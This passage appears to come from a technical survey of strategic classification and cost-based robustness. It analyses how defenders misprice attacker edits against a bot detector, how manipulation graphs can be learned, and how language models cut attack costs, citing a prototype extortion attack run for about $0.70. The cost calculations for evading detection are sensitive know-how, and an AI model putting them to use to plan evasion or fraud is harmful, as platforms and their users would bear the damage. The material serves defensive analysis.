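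Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. Their best evidence is that, among models with equal accuracy, those with utility-bounded training consistently did better against profit-seekers. Against attackers with fixed budgets, neither utility-bounded nor cost-bounded training was better overall, though cost-bounded training did better when the budgets were small. The advice is therefore sound for a bank that faces fraudsters and knows what each payment is worth. It is weaker for a platform that faces political campaigns, because utility-bounded training gives the least protection to accounts that earn little, and a campaign may be willing to use those.

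The recommendation also assumes that attackers can't change their gains. In a further test on card payments, attackers could raise the amount of a payment at a cost of $1 for every extra dollar. Utility-bounded training still beat no defence, but stronger training no longer reliably gave more protection. Even this test was mild, because at that cost raising the amount could never add to the profit directly, whereas a fraudster who can enter a larger amount for free has much more to gain.

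### Prices that are too high and edits that are missing

Understating prices is safe because the computed cost is then a lower bound on the attacker's true cost, but overstating them can make a platform seem more secure than it is. Suppose the platform assumes that verification costs $10 when it actually costs $5. Two replies and verification then seem to cost $14, so the cheapest attack appears to be six replies for $12. The platform concludes that an attacker with $10 is harmless, but that attacker can get through with two replies and verification for $9.

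In this case, the other route caps the estimate at $12, however high the assumed price of verification. More generally, if no assumed price is more than k times the true one, the estimated minimum is at most k times the true minimum, because the attack that is actually cheapest is still on the list at no more than k times its true cost.

No such limit exists when the defender leaves out an edit, which amounts to giving it an infinite price. A platform that omits verification calculates the same $12 minimum as one that prices it at $10, but other omissions could be worse. According to the University of Cambridge, small vendors resell existing accounts and build up new ones by hand. If one of them charged $4 for an account that already passed the detector, the true minimum would be $4, and correcting the prices of replies, likes and verification would not reveal this. A precondition that the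 platform doesn't enforce has the same effect. If it doesn't enforce the three-reply rule, the attacker needs only one reply and verification, for $7.

Setting every assumed price very low can make the detector flag genuine accounts unnecessarily. Suppose the platform wants to stop attackers with $10 by raising the detector's threshold. At the true prices, they can reach a total of 9, so the platform has to flag accounts with totals under 10. If it assumes that everything costs half as much, it will expect them to buy verification and seven replies and reach 14, so it will flag every account under 15, including genuine accounts with totals from 10 to 14.

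### When genuine users change their inputs too

This loss can be larger when genuine users, such as loan applicants, also make changes to get accepted. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a designer who has to choose one classifier without knowing people's costs and can't revise it later.

A simple version has equal numbers of genuine users and bots. The genuine users' scores are normally distributed around 2, the bots' around −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Anyone can afford to raise their score by one point, and will do so if it gets them accepted. The best threshold is then 1, which in effect accepts everyone who started above 0. The table shows what happens if the designer gets the price wrong:

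| Designer's belief | Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Bots accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford one point (correct) | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| They can afford two (price half the true one) | 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| They can't change their score (missing edit) | 0 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Underpricing still keeps the bots out, as the lower-bound argument promises. But overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to 92.0%, exactly as far as with the missing edit. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give a formula for this loss:

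Φ(m/σ) − ½ [ Φ((m − e)/σ) + Φ((m + e)/σ) ]

Here m is the distance of each group's mean from the midpoint, σ is the standard deviation, e is the error in the designer's estimate of how far people will move, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Doubling the error from one point to two increases the loss from 5.7 to 22.7 percentage points.

They also prove a harsher result for linear classifiers. For any two different sets of feature weights in the cost function, there are data on which each cost has a perfect classifier, but every classifier perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other. Those data are the worst case for that pair of costs, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict what usually happens.

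They propose choosing a set of plausible cost functions and minimising the loss under the worst of them. This is fairly easy for a linear classifier, because the cost function matters only through the largest change in score that a person can afford. If verification costs $4 to $7 and replies cost $1.50 to $2.50, the most points a dollar can buy on the bot detector, ignoring the precondition, is between 0.71 and 1.25, so the designer has to consider only that range. The resulting guarantee holds as long as the true costs stay inside the chosen set, but it weakens as the set grows, so including every conceivable price would make it of little use.

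### Learning the edits from behaviour

A defender who doesn't know which changes are possible and worth making can try to learn the manipulation graph. Three methods need different information:

| Method | What the learner sees | What it assumes about the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Lechner and Urner | all the neighbours of each sampled input | it comes close to one in a class of limited complexity |
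| Cohen and colleagues | an input before and after one change | it is on a finite list, and no input has more than k neighbours |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | only the changed input | it is on a finite list |

Lechner and Urner first ask how much harm a wrong graph does. They say that two graphs disagree about a rejected input if it has an accepted neighbour in one graph but not in the other. The distance between the graphs is the largest share of inputs on which they disagree, over all the classifiers under consideration. The true loss is then at most

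ordinary error + share of rejected inputs with an accepted neighbour in the assumed graph + distance

If these are 3%, 4% and 2%, the true loss is at most 9%. Estimating the distance requires no labels, only the complete list of neighbours for each sampled input. For the starting bot account and a gain of $9, this means finding all 12 other accounts within reach. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as many.

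The distance is an average over inputs, which is a weakness for security purposes. A distance of 2% could mean that the graph is right for 98% of accounts and has no edges for the rest. An attacker who can choose which account to start from will look for those accounts with no edges.

The learner in Cohen and colleagues' work needs only one observed change at a time. In each round, it sees a person's original features and then accepts every input except that one, so the person moves to a random neighbour of that input. Among the graphs that contain every observed move and allow some classifier to make no mistakes, the learner picks the one with the fewest neighbours per observed input. It prefers fewer neighbours because a graph with an edge between every pair of inputs would always contain the observed moves. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to k and to the logarithm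 of the number of graphs on the list.

Choosing the smallest graph is dangerous for a defender because a missing edge hides an attack, even though the choice makes sense for accuracy. If the owners of an account with 12 neighbours choose among them at random, the platform has to observe 35 moves before the chance of missing a particular neighbour falls below 5%. Real attackers don't choose at random, and one with an unusual trick may save it for a valuable target. The procedure would also require a bank to let suspicious payments through to see how fraudsters change them.

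The problem gets harder when the learner has less information. Cohen and colleagues show that if the learner sees the original and changed features only after announcing its classifier, every deterministic learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows at least linearly with the number of candidate classifiers or graphs. In their work on the strategic Littlestone dimension, Ahmadi and colleagues handle an unknown graph by running a separate copy of each expert for every graph on a list, so 100 experts and 50 graphs require 5,000 copies. Their guarantee also covers the case where no graph on the list is exactly right, but it weakens as the best graph becomes less accurate.

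### Falling prices

Even correct cost assumptions go out of date. In May 2025, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* concluded that the language-model attacks it described were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but would not stay that way for long. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. If that pace continued, an attack that needed $100 of computing then would need about $3 to $33 eighteen months later.

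*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reported a prototype that ran an entire extortion attack for about $0.70 in fees for a commercial model. If only one run in a thousand led to a payment, the model would cost the attacker $700 per payment. The paper also reported that average ransoms exceeded $2 million because gangs concentrated on large victims. At $700 per payment, someone who would pay only $1,000 also becomes worth attacking. The same comparison of gain and cost applies to evading a classifier, although this example is extortion.

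Automation also changes which attack is cheapest. If a language model cuts the price of a reply to the bot account from $2 to $0.10, six replies cost $0.60, while two replies and verification cost $5.20. If the platform had made verification harder to get because the $9 attack relied on it, that defense would not affect the six-reply attack.

### Costs that many attacks share

Some expenses pay for more than one attack. Suppose a program that writes replies costs $300 and reduces the price of each reply to $0.50. Getting one account past the detector with it costs $303, so the owner of a single account will pay $9 the old way. For n accounts, the program brings the total to

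300 + 3n

which is $3.30 each for 1,000 accounts. If each account earns $8, the old attack never pays, but the new one is profitable for anyone with more than 60 accounts. A transformation graph for one account can't show this, because the $300 doesn't belong to any single account. The defender has to estimate how many accounts one attacker runs. Sellers of fake accounts do the same with SIM cards. The University of Cambridge researchers explain that popular apps cover the cost of a card and smaller platforms bring the profit.

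Attackers may also incur costs in finding edits that work. The search by Kireev and colleagues can take thousands of queries to the model, but they count only the cost of the edits. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that queries also differ in cost, for instance because the platform flags some of them, so it minimises the total cost of the queries rather than their number.

Suppose an ordinary query costs $0.01, and a flagged one costs the attacker a fake account worth $0.10. A search with 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs $55. A search with 2,000 queries, 100 of them flagged, costs only $29. Platforms can make searches more expensive by flagging more queries or by banning the accounts behind them. But an attacker who learns how to beat the detector can reuse that knowledge on other accounts or sell it, so it is safest to assume that the queries for any one attack cost nothing.

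### Prices that respond to the detector

So far, the price list has stayed the same when the platform changes its detector. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, argue that the detector creates demand for the features it rewards, and that sellers set their prices in response. In their model, each feature has one seller with no production costs, and the sellers don't undercut one another. Prices are then proportional to the detector's weights. For the bot detector, verification would cost five times as much as a reply or a batch of likes, and every point would cost the same however the owner bought it.

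The price of a point depends on what buyers can afford. Say that three bot owners need 6, 4 and 2 points and have $6, $10 and $8. They can pay at most $1, $2.50 and $4 per point. Sellers would earn $12 in total at a price of $1, $15 at $2.50 and $8 at $4, so they charge $2.50, and the second and third owners evade the detector. If the platform raises its threshold by one point, each owner needs one more. The most profitable price falls to $2, and the same two owners still evade the detector. In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, raising the threshold also had only a limited effect because prices fell in response. Real sellers have costs, such as SIM cards, which limit how far the price can fall.

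Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, consider effects that arrive later and that the designer can't predict exactly. Their example is university admissions, where making tests optional lowered demand for test preparation and moved spending to essay coaching and other activities. They choose today's classifier β to minimise

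loss today + max over costs in Ω(β) of next year's loss

where Ω(β) is the set of costs that today's choice might lead to, and the designer picks next year's classifier after seeing the actual costs. In experiments on synthetic data and on simulations built from admissions statistics, this method gave up some accuracy in the first year but had a lower total loss. Part of the improvement came from steering costs in a direction that made manipulation harder. The designer still has to specify how each choice might change the costs, and Alhanouti and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may fit their formulas only approximately.

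### Reporting how far the result depends on prices

A single figure such as "$9 to evade" hides all of this. A more useful report gives the cheapest attack over a range of prices. With replies at $2 and likes at $3, the result for the bot account is:

| Price of verification | Cheapest attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | two replies, then verification | $6 |
| $5 | two replies, then verification | $9 |
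| $8 | either route | $12 |
| $10 | six replies | $12 |

The table shows that an error in the price of verification matters only below $8. It should come with a second table for replies and a calculation in which all prices are low at once, since several may fall together.

A test has to vary the assumed prices over a wide range. The prices of likes and comments fell so far between 2018 and 2022 that varying them by 20% would have been almost useless. Each price also needs a date, a country and the purchase's success rate.

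For profit-seeking attackers, one number summarises how close an attack is to being worthwhile. If all prices change by the same factor s, the minimal cost C changes by that factor too, so the attack meets the attacker's margin as long as

s ≤ (g − τ) / C

With no margin, the bot account that earns $20 stays worth attacking until prices rise to 2.2 times their current level. The one that earns $8 is safe today, but the attack breaks even once prices fall by 11%. A platform can report the share of its accounts that become profitable to attack when prices halve or fall to a tenth of their current level. It should report both the attackers' total profit and their average profit per successful attack, since a defence can lower one while raising the other.

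Edits missing from the cost model need a separate test, because varying the prices of the listed edits does not account for them. The defender can add a hypothetical edit and calculate how cheap it would have to be to overturn the result. For the bot account, any unlisted way of gaining six points for less than $9 would overturn it. Someone who knows the market can then judge whether such an offer is likely to exist.
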